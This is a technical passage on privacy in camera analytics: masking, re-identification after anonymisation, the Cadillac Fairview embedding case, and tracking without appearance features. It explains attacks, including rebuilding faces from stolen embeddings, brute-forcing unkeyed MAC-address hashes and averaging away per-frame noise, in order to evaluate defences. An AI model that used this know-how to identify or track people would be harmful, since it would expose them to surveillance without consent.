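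The usual fix is to mask more than the detector found. OpenVeil enlarges each box by 20% on every side and keeps the mask in place for two seconds before and after each detection. In a deliberately difficult set of clips showing 145 people, it covered 120 with neither margin, 137 with only the larger boxes, 136 with only the extra time and 140 with both. To mask the two seconds before a detection, a live system must hold two seconds of raw frames in memory (30 frames in the shop's case) before it can release any.

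How low to set the threshold depends on what a false mask would hide. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a robot-training dataset, limits false face detections to 0.05 per frame, because a stray blur in video from body-worn cameras often covers the hands the robot is meant to learn from. It too extends each detection along the person's track to cover missed frames. A shop that keeps images to check its counts loses nothing when the software masks a pot plant, so it can set a much lower threshold for masking than for counting.

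Staff who check the counter's accuracy in stored images are looking for people the detector missed. If the same detector also does the masking, it leaves those people unmasked. Lowering the resolution of the whole frame as well gives them some protection, because it does not depend on detecting anyone.

### What an alarm loses and what an onlooker can still infer

Counting requires very little image detail, but some systems have to recognise unusual events, such as a person running or a bicycle on a footpath. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) altered videos in about a dozen ways and measured how much each alteration harmed this kind of detection and how much private information it hid. They trained two networks on each version of the videos. The first learned what normal footage looks like so that it could flag departures from it. The second was trained to predict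 private attributes, namely skin tone, gender, nudity, relationships between people and whether a face was visible.

The researchers evaluate the alarm by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. AUC equals the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen abnormal clip higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. They measure leakage by cMAP, or class-wise mean average precision, where lower means better privacy. For each attribute, the network ranks the test videos by how likely they are to show it. Average precision is high when the videos that do show it are near the top, and cMAP is the mean over all the attributes.

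| Alteration | Alarm quality on CUHK Avenue (AUC, %) | Attribute leakage on PA-HMDB (cMAP, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw video | 83.01 | 70.20 |
| Every fifth frame | 77.06 | 68.98 |
| Every tenth frame | 73.43 | 68.24 |
| Shrunk by a factor of 2 | 73.86 | 65.34 |
| Shrunk by a factor of 4 | 72.17 | 64.32 |
| People blurred | 75.60 | 62.35 |
| People masked | 68.37 | 59.10 |
| Background removed | 50.62 | 68.23 |
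| Every fifth frame, people blurred | 73.93 | 61.35 |

Keeping every tenth frame lowered the alarm's score by 9.6 points and reduced leakage by only 2. Blurring people lowered the score by 7.4 points and reduced leakage by 7.9. Discarding frames is a poor way to hide what people look like, since one clear picture of a face shows as much as ten. In the shop, keeping a tenth of the frames would still leave 12 pictures of each visitor. The small drop in leakage is also partly due to the design of the experiment, because the networks always received ten frames at a time. Wider spacing made those frames cover a longer stretch of video, but the second network had just as many pictures to work from.

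Discarding frames does slightly better on a second leakage score, F1, which combines the share of guesses that were correct with the share of attributes found. Keeping only every tenth frame lowered F1 from 0.396 to 0.321, but blurring lowered it to 0.211 and masking to 0.198, so the methods rank in the same order.

Masking hid the most but badly damaged the alarm. On UCSD Ped1, another fixed-camera dataset, it cut AUC from 79.10 to 57.25, not far above the 50 expected by chance. Removing the background damaged the alarm even more and hid almost nothing, presumably because the people were still visible. Aslam and colleagues recommend keeping every fifth frame and blurring people. But in their results, adding frame-dropping to blurring lowers AUC on CUHK Avenue by 1.7 points and improves cMAP by 1 point, so blurring alone looks about as good.

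The two columns describe different footage. CUHK Avenue is fixed-camera video without labels for private attributes, and PA-HMDB is 515 clips of human actions with such labels. The researchers applied the same alteration to both, as is common in this field, but the same blur may hide much more of a distant pedestrian than of someone filmed close up. So nobody has shown that one video gives both 75.60 and 62.35. The results also don't include a baseline for guessing. A network that guesses gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of videos with the attribute, which can be high for a common one, so some of the 59.10 that remains under masking may not be leakage.

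### Matching an altered person to the original

An attribute score does not measure linkability, because a network that cannot tell a shopper's gender from a blurred picture may still match it to another picture of her. Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, tested this at the Technical University of Munich while evaluating MOSAIC, their system for replacing everyone in a video with invented people.

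MOSAIC first finds everything in the video that looks like a person, and a multimodal language model checks each candidate so that the system does not repaint portraits and shadows. The system keeps uncertain cases, because missing a person is worse than spoiling some background. A language model then describes the real person's gender, age, build, skin tone and clothing, and the software picks a different value for each. A video generator fills the greyed-out area with someone who fits the new description. The generator receives the shape of that area but none of the person's original pixels.

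The researchers took 50 clips from OpenHumanVid, a large collection of third-person videos, and treated each clip as one identity. They drew the queries from the first 40% of each original clip and the gallery from the last 40% of each altered clip, so that a network could not succeed by matching the same moment. They used ready-made networks that recognise people by general appearance (OSNet), face (ArcFace) and gait, the way a person walks (GaitBase). The table gives each network's Rank-1 score and the share of people a standard detector could still find after the alteration.

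| Treatment | Appearance (%) | Face (%) | Gait (%) | People still detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 98.4 | 83.0 | n/a |
| Face replaced (DeepPrivacy2) | 97.5 | 22.4 | 76.6 | 96.2 |
| Whole body blurred | 78.7 | 68.2 | 61.7 | 81.3 |
| Whole body replaced (DeepPrivacy2) | 33.1 | 4.9 | 74.5 | 93.4 |
| Whole body replaced (MOSAIC) | 24.5 | 4.9 | 42.6 | 89.5 |
| Masked with grey | 6.1 | 4.1 | 21.3 | 8.1 |

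Replacing only the face, with an older tool called DeepPrivacy2, did nothing to stop matching by appearance. The rise from 95.0 to 97.5 is well within the margin of error, and OSNet was probably relying on clothes and build all along. This undermines the claim of many products that blurring faces makes images anonymous. A face blur helps against face recognition, and against a guard who might know the customer, but it barely reduces linkability.

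Whole-body blur reduced appearance matching to 78.7%. A version of OSNet trained on general photographs instead of pedestrians matched only 36.8% of the blurred clips, though it matched 91.6% of unaltered ones. Testing with that network alone would have overstated the protection from blurring, because it matched less than half as many blurred clips as the pedestrian-trained version.

The grey mask's 6.1% may also understate the risk. The test uses a detector to crop people out of the altered video, and the detector mostly failed to recognise grey shapes as people. Only 8 of the 50 clips still had anyone in the gallery, and the rest counted as failures for the attacker. An attacker with a real archive could find the flat grey pixels without a detector and work with the outline. In a second test, on video from visitors' camera glasses in a Vienna museum, GaitBase matched 77.6% of the masked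 clips to the originals when both came from the same moments. It matched 18.8% when they came from different moments, but it did no better on the unaltered museum video.

Because the detector has trouble with grey shapes, a shop that masks people before storing images cannot rerun the software on those images to test an improved version, although staff can still count the shapes by eye. Images in which people are blurred or replaced can mostly still be used for such tests.

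MOSAIC did best of the methods that leave a believable person in the picture, but its 24.5% is still about twelve times the 2% expected from guessing. The figure is rough because the test used so few clips, and the researchers' 95% interval runs from 14.8% to 35.2%. The test also differs from the shop's situation in three ways. An attacker searching a month of 150,000 person-visits would face a far larger gallery, which normally lowers Rank-1. Each clip has its own scenery, some of which gets into the crops and may have helped the networks, whereas every picture from the shop door has the same background. The two halves of a clip also show the same person in the same clothes moments apart, which is much easier than recognising last week's customer in a different coat.

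However, all the networks were off the shelf. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) found that leading re-identification models did much worse on footage from Iran and Iraq, where many people dress alike, and that training on local images raised Rank-1 accuracy by about 40%. An attacker with the shop's own footage could also train on it, or could train on pairs of original and altered pictures to learn what survives the alteration. Chen and colleagues propose testing such adaptive attackers next.

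Replacement is also slow. Generating the new people for one museum clip of at most 81 frames took a median of 409 seconds on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics card. At one clip per person-visit, processing a day's 5,000 visits would take nearly 24 days on one card, excluding the time needed to find the people. Fifty sample clips would take under six hours, so the method could suit a small set of images but not a continuous recording. Replacement is of little use for people counting anyway. Yang and Hostens decided against synthetic people for their barn videos because they would add content that the camera never recorded. A shop checking whether its counter overlooks children could not use images in which the software has changed everyone's age.

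### Gait and clothing after replacement

Gait was the hardest cue to remove in the Munich test. MOSAIC cut gait matching from 83.0% to 42.6%, but DeepPrivacy2's full-body mode cut it only to 74.5%. Gait is hard to remove by replacing people because a replacement is useful when the new person does what the original person did, including walking the same way.

Bharadwaj, Danier and colleagues (2026) at the University of Edinburgh and Toyota Motor Europe found the same with a different system, *StablePrivacy*, which extracts the real person's pose in each frame and has an image generator draw a new person in that pose. They tested it on MARS, a collection of short video tracks of pedestrians from six campus cameras, using two versions of GaitBase trained on different data. Gait Rank-1 fell from 24.7% to 13.0% with one version and from 22.4% to 12.8% with the other. With DeepPrivacy2, it fell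 to 15.0% and 13.6% respectively.

These percentages are much lower than those from OpenHumanVid, mainly because the search is harder, as the scores on unaltered video show. The proportion of successful matches that each tool removed is more informative. MOSAIC and StablePrivacy each removed a little under half. DeepPrivacy2 removed about 40% on MARS but only a tenth on OpenHumanVid, so a tool's performance on one dataset is a weak guide to its performance on another.

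Altering a person's gait in video is difficult. *GaitProtector* (2026), which proposes a way to give people someone else's gait, reports that strong changes to the body's outline tend to break the motion, while mild ones leave patterns that modern networks can still detect. An operator that doesn't need to record movement can more easily avoid this problem by keeping single images instead of video, since a still image shows the body's outline but not the walk.

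Clothing can also survive replacement. StablePrivacy passes some coarse structure from the original image to the generator to keep the picture realistic, and this carries over the type and colour of clothes. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that this identifies someone only if nobody else in the dataset is dressed that way, so it affects a few individuals, not the average person. The woman in the yellow raincoat may be one of the few. On a dry day she could be the only customer in yellow, and if her replacement also wears a yellow coat, anyone who saw her that morning can pick her out.

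## What feature vectors reveal after the image is deleted

A camera system can delete every frame and still keep the embeddings it computed from them. Vendors also call these lists of numbers feature vectors or, for faces, templates. Software can match them and sometimes reconstruct the face, although vendors often describe them as anonymous because nobody can see a face in a few hundred numbers.

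### How software matches two embeddings

An encoder is the network that computes an embedding. An embedding of 512 numbers is easiest to picture as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions, and training makes the arrows for one person point in nearly the same direction. To compare embeddings $a$ and $b$, software usually calculates their cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the arrows:

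$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between two images' feature vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$, the software treats the two images as showing the same person.

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image. A woman in a yellow raincoat gets (2, 1, 2) on Monday and (2, 2, 1) on Thursday, and a stranger gets (1, −2, 2). Each vector has magnitude 3. The cosine similarity between her two visits is (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89, while the similarity between her Monday visit and the stranger's is (2 − 2 + 4) / 9 = 0.44. With a threshold of 0.7, the software links her two visits to each other but not to the stranger's.

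A lower threshold finds more of her visits but also more strangers. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (George, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual target for face recognition at between one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one in a million. Comparing one embedding with the shop's archive of 150,000 person-visits takes about 77 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. At one false match in 10,000, the search would return about 15 strangers along with the woman's own visits. At one in a million, it would usually return no strangers.

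An embedding works as a persistent identifier even when no name is stored with it. Somebody can add the name later by running the same encoder on a captioned photograph of the person, such as one from an employer's website, and searching the archive for similar embeddings.

### Five million embeddings at Cadillac Fairview

In the summer of 2018, the shopping-centre company Cadillac Fairview ran software on touch-screen maps in 12 of its Canadian malls to estimate visitors' age and gender, using a small camera behind the glass at the edge of each screen. That July, somebody posted a photograph on Reddit of a screen in a Calgary mall showing the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer". The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia investigated, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of The Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020)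 reports their findings.

When a face came into view, the software cut it out of the frame and held the picture in memory for a few milliseconds. It gave the face a random number, and a visitor who walked away and came back got a new one. FaceNet, an encoder built for face recognition, turned the picture into an embedding so the software could distinguish several people at one kiosk. The software also estimated how likely the person was to belong to each of eight age groups and two genders, and overwrote the picture.

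Cadillac Fairview called this Anonymous Video Analytics and argued that it collected no personal information. It said that the software processed everything locally and in real time, compared nobody with a database of known people, and kept only the age and gender estimates. It also commissioned a report from an engineering professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, who concluded that the stored estimates were anonymous and that nobody could trace them to a particular customer. He had worked from parts of the program's code, two notices from the regulators and a letter from the company. His report mentioned FaceNet, which contradicted the company's claim that the software had no facial recognition capabilities.

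The investigators copied records from a kiosk at the company's headquarters and then obtained the database of Mappedin, the firm that supplied the software. It held 5,061,324 face embeddings, each stored with the random number, the age and gender estimates, the mall, the kiosk, the camera and the time. The database was on a server that Mappedin had taken out of service but could easily restart. Mappedin could not explain why it had collected the embeddings, because the programmer responsible had left. At 512 numbers each, five million embeddings would take up about 10 gigabytes, which is easy to overlook.

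The random numbers did not protect anyone, because each was stored in the same record as an embedding. Anyone with the database could have compared embeddings to find the same person at another kiosk, on another day or in another city. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had tried this, and they could not tell how many people the five million embeddings represented.

The commissioners rejected both the company's argument and the professor's conclusion. They held that the pictures were personal information even though the software kept them only for moments, and that computing the embeddings was a further collection, of biometric information. Each embedding came from one particular person, and the software used it to distinguish that person from others. The commissioners agreed that an age and gender estimate would be anonymous by itself. But the Canadian legal test is whether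 there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person, and they found that an estimate stored with an embedding, a place and a time exceeded that threshold. The professor had judged the estimates without considering the rest of the record.

Cadillac Fairview also relied on a white paper from Ontario's privacy commissioner about this kind of software. The commissioners replied that the paper concerned an Ontario law limited to recorded information, while the laws in this case had no such limit.

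Mappedin also still had 16 one-hour videos of visitors, three of them with sound, which the company had filmed over three days at two Ontario malls to calibrate the software. Stickers on the mall doors said that the company recorded video for "safety and security". The closest the company came to explaining the kiosks was a passage about 2,300 words into a 5,000-word privacy policy. The commissioners held that the company should have asked each visitor for express consent at the screen.

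The company had already switched the software off. It deleted the embeddings and videos it did not need for legal purposes, but still denied that it had collected personal information through the software and refused to promise that it would get opt-in consent if it used the software again. The kiosks needed an embedding only while a visitor stood at the screen, so saving it added nothing to the age and gender statistics the company wanted. The investigators discovered the saved embeddings by examining the stored data. Neither the company's description nor the professor's review had revealed them.

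### Why the malls' Wi-Fi identifiers were different

The same investigation cleared the company's Wi-Fi tracking, although that system recognised returning phones. The company detected phones with Wi-Fi switched on at all 19 of its Canadian malls. Each phone sends a MAC address, a 48-bit number that identifies the device on a network. A contractor, Aislelabs, put this number through a hash, a one-way function whose output looks unrelated to the input, and then replaced the hash with a random identifier. Aislelabs could still tell first-time visitors from repeat ones, but it located phones only to a zone containing several shops. The Toronto Eaton Centre had 29 of these zones.

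The commissioners accepted that this was not personal information in that setting. The locations were too coarse and too confined to the malls to reveal where someone lived or worked. Hashing and randomisation also made it impractical to connect an identifier with anything else known about the phone's owner. The commissioners stressed that a MAC address can be personal information elsewhere, even after hashing.

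The Wi-Fi identifier and the face embedding were both persistent, but an outsider could do much more with the embedding. FaceNet is public, so anyone with a person's photograph can compute an embedding and look for it in a stolen database. Someone who knows a phone's MAC address cannot compute its random identifier and would need Aislelabs' own records to find it. Hashing the address alone can be weaker protection. Unless the hash also includes a secret key, a graphics card that tests ten billion addresses a second could try all 281 trillion or so possible 48-bit addresses in about eight hours.

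Applying an ordinary hash to embeddings would prevent the software from matching two photographs of the same person. The two embeddings differ slightly, and a hash turns slightly different inputs into completely different outputs.

European regulators might judge the Wi-Fi data more strictly, because the EDPB's draft guidelines treat the ability to link a person's records as a warning sign in itself.

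### Rebuilding a face from its embedding

Template inversion is a way to find a face that gives the same embedding as a stolen one. An attacker can't run the encoder backwards to recover the original photograph, because the encoder discards most of the image, but a face with the same embedding is enough. In one approach, an image generator draws a face, the encoder computes its embedding, and a program keeps adjusting the face to bring that embedding closer to the stolen one. In another, the attacker trains a network on many pairs of photographs and embeddings until it can turn an embedding directly into a face. The embedding supplies what distinguishes the person, and the generator fills in plausible details for the rest, such as the lighting.

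A rebuilt face can produce a match in the encoder under attack without looking like the person, because the reconstruction program may exploit quirks of that one network. Researchers therefore also test rebuilt faces with other recognition networks and compare them with other photographs of the same person.

*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt faces from the feature vectors of FaceNet, the encoder used in the mall kiosks. Averaged over four recognition networks, including FaceNet, the rebuilt faces matched the source photograph in 97% of tests on one collection of photographs and 90% on another. They matched other photographs of the same person in 85% and 75% of tests. FaceNet resisted the attack best of the four encoders tested, even though two of the others were designed to resist inversion. For those two, the rebuilt faces matched other photographs of the person in 84% to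 93% of tests.

People recognised the rebuilt faces too. Ten participants looked at faces rebuilt from one of the inversion-resistant encoders and tried to pick the real person from three similar-looking candidates. They chose correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Wang and colleagues set their threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common, which is looser than a security system would normally use. In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) used a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand. Faces they rebuilt from the embeddings of ArcFace, a newer encoder, still matched other photographs of the same person in 95% of tests, but the rate fell to 33% on photographs with large differences in age. The attack needs only the stolen embedding and the ability to submit pictures to the encoder.

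That result raises a problem for a Chinese regulation that the same researchers quote, in force since June 2025. It generally forbids organisations to store raw face images without separate consent and directs them to use distinctive features for recognition instead. If those features come from an encoder like ArcFace, someone who steals them may still be able to reconstruct a recognisable face.

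A thief may not know which encoder produced the embeddings. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a single inversion program trained on five encoders, including FaceNet. With the same one-in-a-thousand threshold, faces rebuilt from FaceNet embeddings matched the source photograph in 99% of tests and other photographs of the person in 57%. For six encoders outside its training, the rebuilt faces matched the source photograph in 25% to 37% of tests. Earlier inversion programs, each trained on one encoder, succeeded in about one in a thousand tests on these six, the rate expected by chance. Keeping the encoder secret therefore makes the attack less likely to succeed but no longer prevents it.

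All these experiments used photographs of faces, mostly much clearer than the shop's. A camera at a touch screen captures a similar view of visitors' faces, but a camera above a shop entrance captures them from further away and at an angle. The researchers did not test embeddings from entrance-camera images, or the whole-body embeddings that re-identification networks compute. The established risk with whole-body embeddings is that they can be used to link people between cameras.

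### Identity in general-purpose encoders

Many systems use encoders that were not trained to recognise faces. CLIP learned to match pictures with text, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures without labels, and SSCD detects copied images. George and colleagues work at Persona, an online identity verification company with an interest in whether such encoders count as biometric. They used four inversion attacks to try to rebuild faces from feature vectors. Faces rebuilt from the vectors of dedicated face-recognition encoders passed verification in 67% to 100% of cases, depending on the attack. For the general encoders, one attack had a success rate at or near zero, and the other three succeeded in 1% to 9% of cases.

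Even those few successes may be mostly luck. George and colleagues also used the loose threshold at which false matches and false non-matches are equally common. In Wang and colleagues' FaceNet tests on celebrity photographs, 4.4% of randomly generated faces passed as the target.

An embedding that cannot be turned back into a face may still link two pictures of the same person, so George and colleagues measured linking separately. They trained a simple matching program on embeddings of 320 people and tested it on 80 others, with 20 photographs of each. They aimed for one false match in 10,000 comparisons and recorded the share of same-person pairs that the program recognised. The table gives the results on two collections of celebrity photographs when the program learned from 16 pictures of each training person. "Projected" refers to a treatment that removes identity information.

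| Encoder | CelebA, raw (%) | CelebA, projected (%) | VGGFace2, raw (%) | VGGFace2, projected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 94.0 | n/a | 79.6 | n/a |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Suppose the shop's pictures were as good as the CelebA ones, and a regular customer visited 30 times in a month. A search starting from one of her visits would find about 27 of the other 29 with ArcFace and about 6 with CLIP. Either search would also return about 15 strangers, so most of the CLIP matches would be wrong. Someone who also knew roughly when she shopped could rule out many of the strangers.

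These figures are for crops of faces. A CLIP embedding of a whole person is computed from much more visual information, including the yellow raincoat. George and colleagues found that the general encoders respond strongly to what surrounds a face, even in a tight crop. The encoders' low scores for faces therefore do not rule out using a whole-person embedding to link a shopper's visits on the same day by her clothes.

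### Removing the identity directions

The treatment in the table is a projection. George and colleagues average each training person's embeddings, which mostly cancels out differences in pose and lighting, and subtract the average of everyone. What remains shows the directions in which people differ from one another. They find the $r$ strongest of these directions, put them in the columns of a matrix $U_r$, and remove them from every embedding $z$:

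$$P = I - U_r U_r^{\top}, \qquad \tilde{z} = \frac{Pz}{\|Pz\|}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves an embedding unchanged, so $P$ keeps everything except the chosen directions. In the three-number example, suppose people differ mainly in the second number. Removing it turns the woman's visits into (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 1), and the stranger's into (1, 0, 2). Her Monday visit now has a similarity of 0.95 to both her Thursday visit and the stranger's visit, so any threshold that matches her two visits also matches her Monday visit to the stranger's.

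Real embeddings have to lose many more directions, 192 for CLIP, DINOv3 and SSCD and 256 for DINOv2, which is between a third and half of these models' dimensions. Performance on other tasks usually fell only slightly. When everyday photographs were classified by comparing each with its nearest neighbours, DINOv2 kept all of its original accuracy, CLIP 98% and DINOv3 97%. SSCD kept only 85%, though it kept 95% or more of its performance at detecting copies, the task it was built for. Applying the projection is a single matrix multiplication and takes less than a millisecond. Finding the directions requires labelled photographs, in this case 20 each of 320 people, but a projection built from one collection mostly worked on the other.

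The protection is less certain than the drawbacks. George and colleagues say the remaining linkability is in the low single digits, but CLIP's stayed between 10% and 15% on CelebA in every version of the test. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a rate of one false match in 10,000. In another set of runs with what appears to be the same setup, CLIP started at 7.3% and fell to 3.5%, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

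A more flexible matching program recognised 26.9% of pairs from the raw CLIP embeddings, more than the simple program did. After projection it recognised only 0.5%, while the simple program still recognised 13.0%. A more capable attacker should not do worse, so the 0.5% may reflect a poorly fitted program more than an absence of information. The researchers say that the method guarantees nothing against attackers who look for more complicated patterns. The method also barely changed the success of the inversion attacks, which was already low.

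George and colleagues did not apply the projection to face-recognition encoders, whose embeddings are meant to identify people. The projection might suit a shop that searches its pictures for abandoned trolleys and wants to avoid recognising customers as a side effect. A shop that stores FaceNet or re-identification embeddings would have to delete them.

### Sending features to a cloud

Some designs split the analysis between an edge device and a remote server, and send the server features instead of images. *A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from China Telecom's AI institute, TeleAI, describes such a camera for detecting falls, fights and smoking in public toilets. The device finds faces and private body parts and slightly alters the image so that a vision-language model (a network that interprets images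 and answers in text) pays less attention to those areas. It then computes embeddings, adds random noise to them, and sends them encrypted to the cloud, which returns written alerts.

Song and colleagues say this makes it impossible to reconstruct the image, but they report no reconstruction attempt or accuracy figures, and they leave stronger formal guarantees to future work. Their mathematics sets a goal for the software but does not show how close the software gets to it. As printed, their main formula also rewards the link to sensitive areas that it should penalise, probably because of a notation error.

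Steering one model's attention away from a face does not stop a different program from using whatever remains in the embeddings, and earlier attacks give more reasons to doubt this protection. In 2015 Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi showed that several layers of an ordinary image-recognition network retain enough information to reconstruct the photograph. Wang and colleagues broke encoders that were claimed to resist inversion, and those claims had at least been tested in experiments. Vision-language models usually take in a separate embedding for each small patch of an image, so the cloud would probably receive much more than the single embedding per face used in the inversion tests.

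Added noise protects video less than it protects a single picture. If the device adds fresh noise to every frame, an attacker can average the frames and cancel much of it. Averaging 120 frames of someone standing still cuts independent noise to about an eleventh of its original size.

The same team's next design, in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is more convincing. The edge device erases each person from the frame, draws a skeleton figure in the same pose, and only then computes the embedding. An attacker who inverts that embedding should get a skeleton in a room, because the encoder never received the person's face or clothes. The device also sends the cloud an image of the empty background, each person's joint coordinates, the camera number and the time. The cloud uses them to draw an animated scene that staff can review after an incident.

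Like the masking methods for stored images, this design fails when the device doesn't detect someone, and a single miss in a toilet could be serious. The joint coordinates also preserve how a person walks, the cue that survived best when Chen and colleagues replaced people in video. Song and colleagues again report no experiments, although the obvious one would be easy to run. Anyone with one of these cameras could film volunteers, train an inversion program on the pairs of images and transmitted data, and check who is recognisable in the reconstructed images.

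## Tracking and counting people without appearance features

The example shop's detector finds each of the day's 5,000 visitors about 120 times, so adding up detections would give about 120 times the true number of visitors. The software has to work out which detections show the same person. It only needs to match detections between consecutive frames, and since people barely move in a fifteenth of a second, their positions are usually enough to do this.

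A shop could avoid matching by dividing the day's detections by 120, but the result is accurate only if visitors stay in view for 8 seconds on average. If rain makes them linger in the doorway for 10 seconds, the same 5,000 people produce 750,000 detections and the estimate rises to 6,250. Division also cannot distinguish people entering from people leaving, so counters normally use a tracker.

### Matching boxes by position

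Most trackers that work from a detector's boxes descend from SORT, published in 2016, which uses no information about what people look like. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, sets out the steps that SORT repeats for every frame:

1. The detector finds people, and the tracker keeps the boxes whose confidence scores pass a threshold.
2. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's position from noisy measurements, predicts where each existing track's box will be in the new frame. It assumes that the box keeps moving at its current speed.
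3. The tracker measures how much each predicted box overlaps each new one.
4. The Hungarian algorithm, a method for pairing up two lists, picks the pairs with the greatest total overlap.
5. For each pair, the Kalman filter blends the predicted box with the detected one, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two, and updates the speed.
6. A new box without a partner starts a provisional track, which becomes a real one after matches in three consecutive frames. By default, SORT deletes an existing track after a single frame without a match.

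The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose the woman in the yellow raincoat fills a box 240 pixels wide and 780 tall and is moving right by 40 pixels a frame. The filter predicts that her next box will be 40 pixels further right. The detector then finds her 10 pixels to the right of that prediction and 20 pixels below it. The predicted and detected boxes share 230 × 760 = 174,800 pixels and together cover 199,600, so the IoU is 0.88. The box of a man beside her is the same size but 200 pixels to the right of her predicted box, so its IoU with that prediction is 31,200 / 343,200 = 0.09.

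ByteTrack, a widely used successor to SORT, rejects any pair of boxes that overlap by less than 0.2, so it could not confuse these two people. Even without motion prediction, the woman's overlap with her own previous box would fall to 0.2 only if she moved 160 pixels between frames, which would require fewer than four frames per second.

*ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) improved on SORT by using low-confidence detections that earlier trackers threw away. When one person walks behind another, the detector often still finds the person behind, but with a low confidence score. ByteTrack first matches high-scoring boxes to tracks, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the remaining tracks. A low-scoring box where a track should be is probably a half-hidden person, and ByteTrack discards low-scoring boxes that match nothing. It also keeps a lost track for 30 frames, which is two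 seconds in the shop. On MOT17, a standard collection of pedestrian videos, these changes cut identity switches, where a person's track identifier changes partway through, from SORT's 291 to 159.

### What embeddings add

A tracker can't rely on position to match a person to their earlier track if they disappear for so long that their predicted position drifts away from their real one. *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (Wojke, Bewley and Paulus, 2017) introduced DeepSORT to handle these cases. DeepSORT passes a cropped image of each person through a re-identification network, which returns an embedding of 128 numbers, and stores up to 100 recent embeddings per track. It assigns a new detection to the track with the most similar stored embedding, if the position is also plausible.

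On one benchmark, DeepSORT reduced identity switches from SORT's 1,423 to 781. Some of that improvement probably had nothing to do with appearance, because DeepSORT kept lost tracks for 30 frames, while SORT's default is one. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that trackers can reduce identity switches without appearance features. On the MOT17 videos, ByteTrack made 159 switches without any embeddings, against DeepSORT's 239.

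*BoT-SORT* (Aharon, Orfaig and Bobrovsky, 2022) uses embeddings more cautiously. Its tracker stores one running average of the embeddings per track and uses it only when the new box overlaps the predicted one by more than half. The paper also reports results without embeddings, so readers can see how much the embeddings contribute.

### What leaving them out costs

The two main scores in these comparisons are IDF1 and HOTA. IDF1 pairs each real person with at most one track over the whole video, then counts the detections that fit this pairing (IDTP), the tracker's detections that do not (IDFP) and the real appearances it leaves uncovered (IDFN):

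$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{\text{IDTP}}{\text{IDTP} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{IDFP} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{IDFN}}$$

*HOTA* (2020) introduced a score that gives equal weight to finding people and to keeping hold of them. Detection accuracy (DetA) is the share of real and reported boxes that match each other. For association accuracy (AssA), each correct box gets a score for how closely its track coincides with that person's real path, and AssA is the average. HOTA is the geometric mean of the two, averaged over 19 thresholds for how closely boxes must overlap:

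$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha}$$

Suppose the tracker detects the woman perfectly in all 120 frames but gives her a new identifier after the 70th. Only the longer piece counts as correct for IDF1, which is 70 / (70 + 25 + 25) = 58%. DetA is 100%, AssA is 51% and HOTA is 72%. The break greatly lowers both IDF1 and HOTA, but a counter that records crossings of a line across the doorway would still count her once.

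The table compares the same tracker with and without embeddings. The first two rows come from Aharon and colleagues, the third from Adžemović's survey and the last from Zhang and colleagues.

| Footage | Tracker | HOTA without | HOTA with | IDF1 without | IDF1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOT17, pedestrians, some moving cameras | BoT-SORT | 64.6 | 65.0 | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| MOT20, dense crowds, fixed cameras | BoT-SORT | 62.6 | 63.3 | 76.3 | 77.5 |
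| DanceTrack, dancers in similar clothes | ByteTrack | 53.8 | 59.0 | n/a | n/a |
| BDD100K, filmed from cars | ByteTrack | n/a | n/a | 48.9 | 54.8 |

Appearance embeddings add about half a point of HOTA and about a point of IDF1 when people walk normally in front of a fixed camera. The benchmark closest to the shop is MOT20, which is far harder, with roughly 120 people in an average frame compared with 0.46 in the shop. The gains are large for dancers, who change direction abruptly, and for video from moving cars, where motion prediction fails because the frame rate is low and the camera moves. These conditions don't apply at a shop entrance.

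Embeddings also work badly alone. When Aharon and colleagues matched people by appearance only, HOTA on their MOT17 validation videos was 62.4, compared with 69.1 for box overlap and 69.2 for the two combined. The test probably overstates how well embeddings work, because the re-identification network was trained on the first half of the same videos. *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking* (Yang, Shim and colleagues, 2026) criticises this common practice because the two halves share scenes and people.

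Computing embeddings also slows tracking. On the researchers' hardware, ByteTrack ran at 29.6 frames a second without embeddings and 11.8 with them. The slower rate would not keep up with the shop's 15 frames a second.

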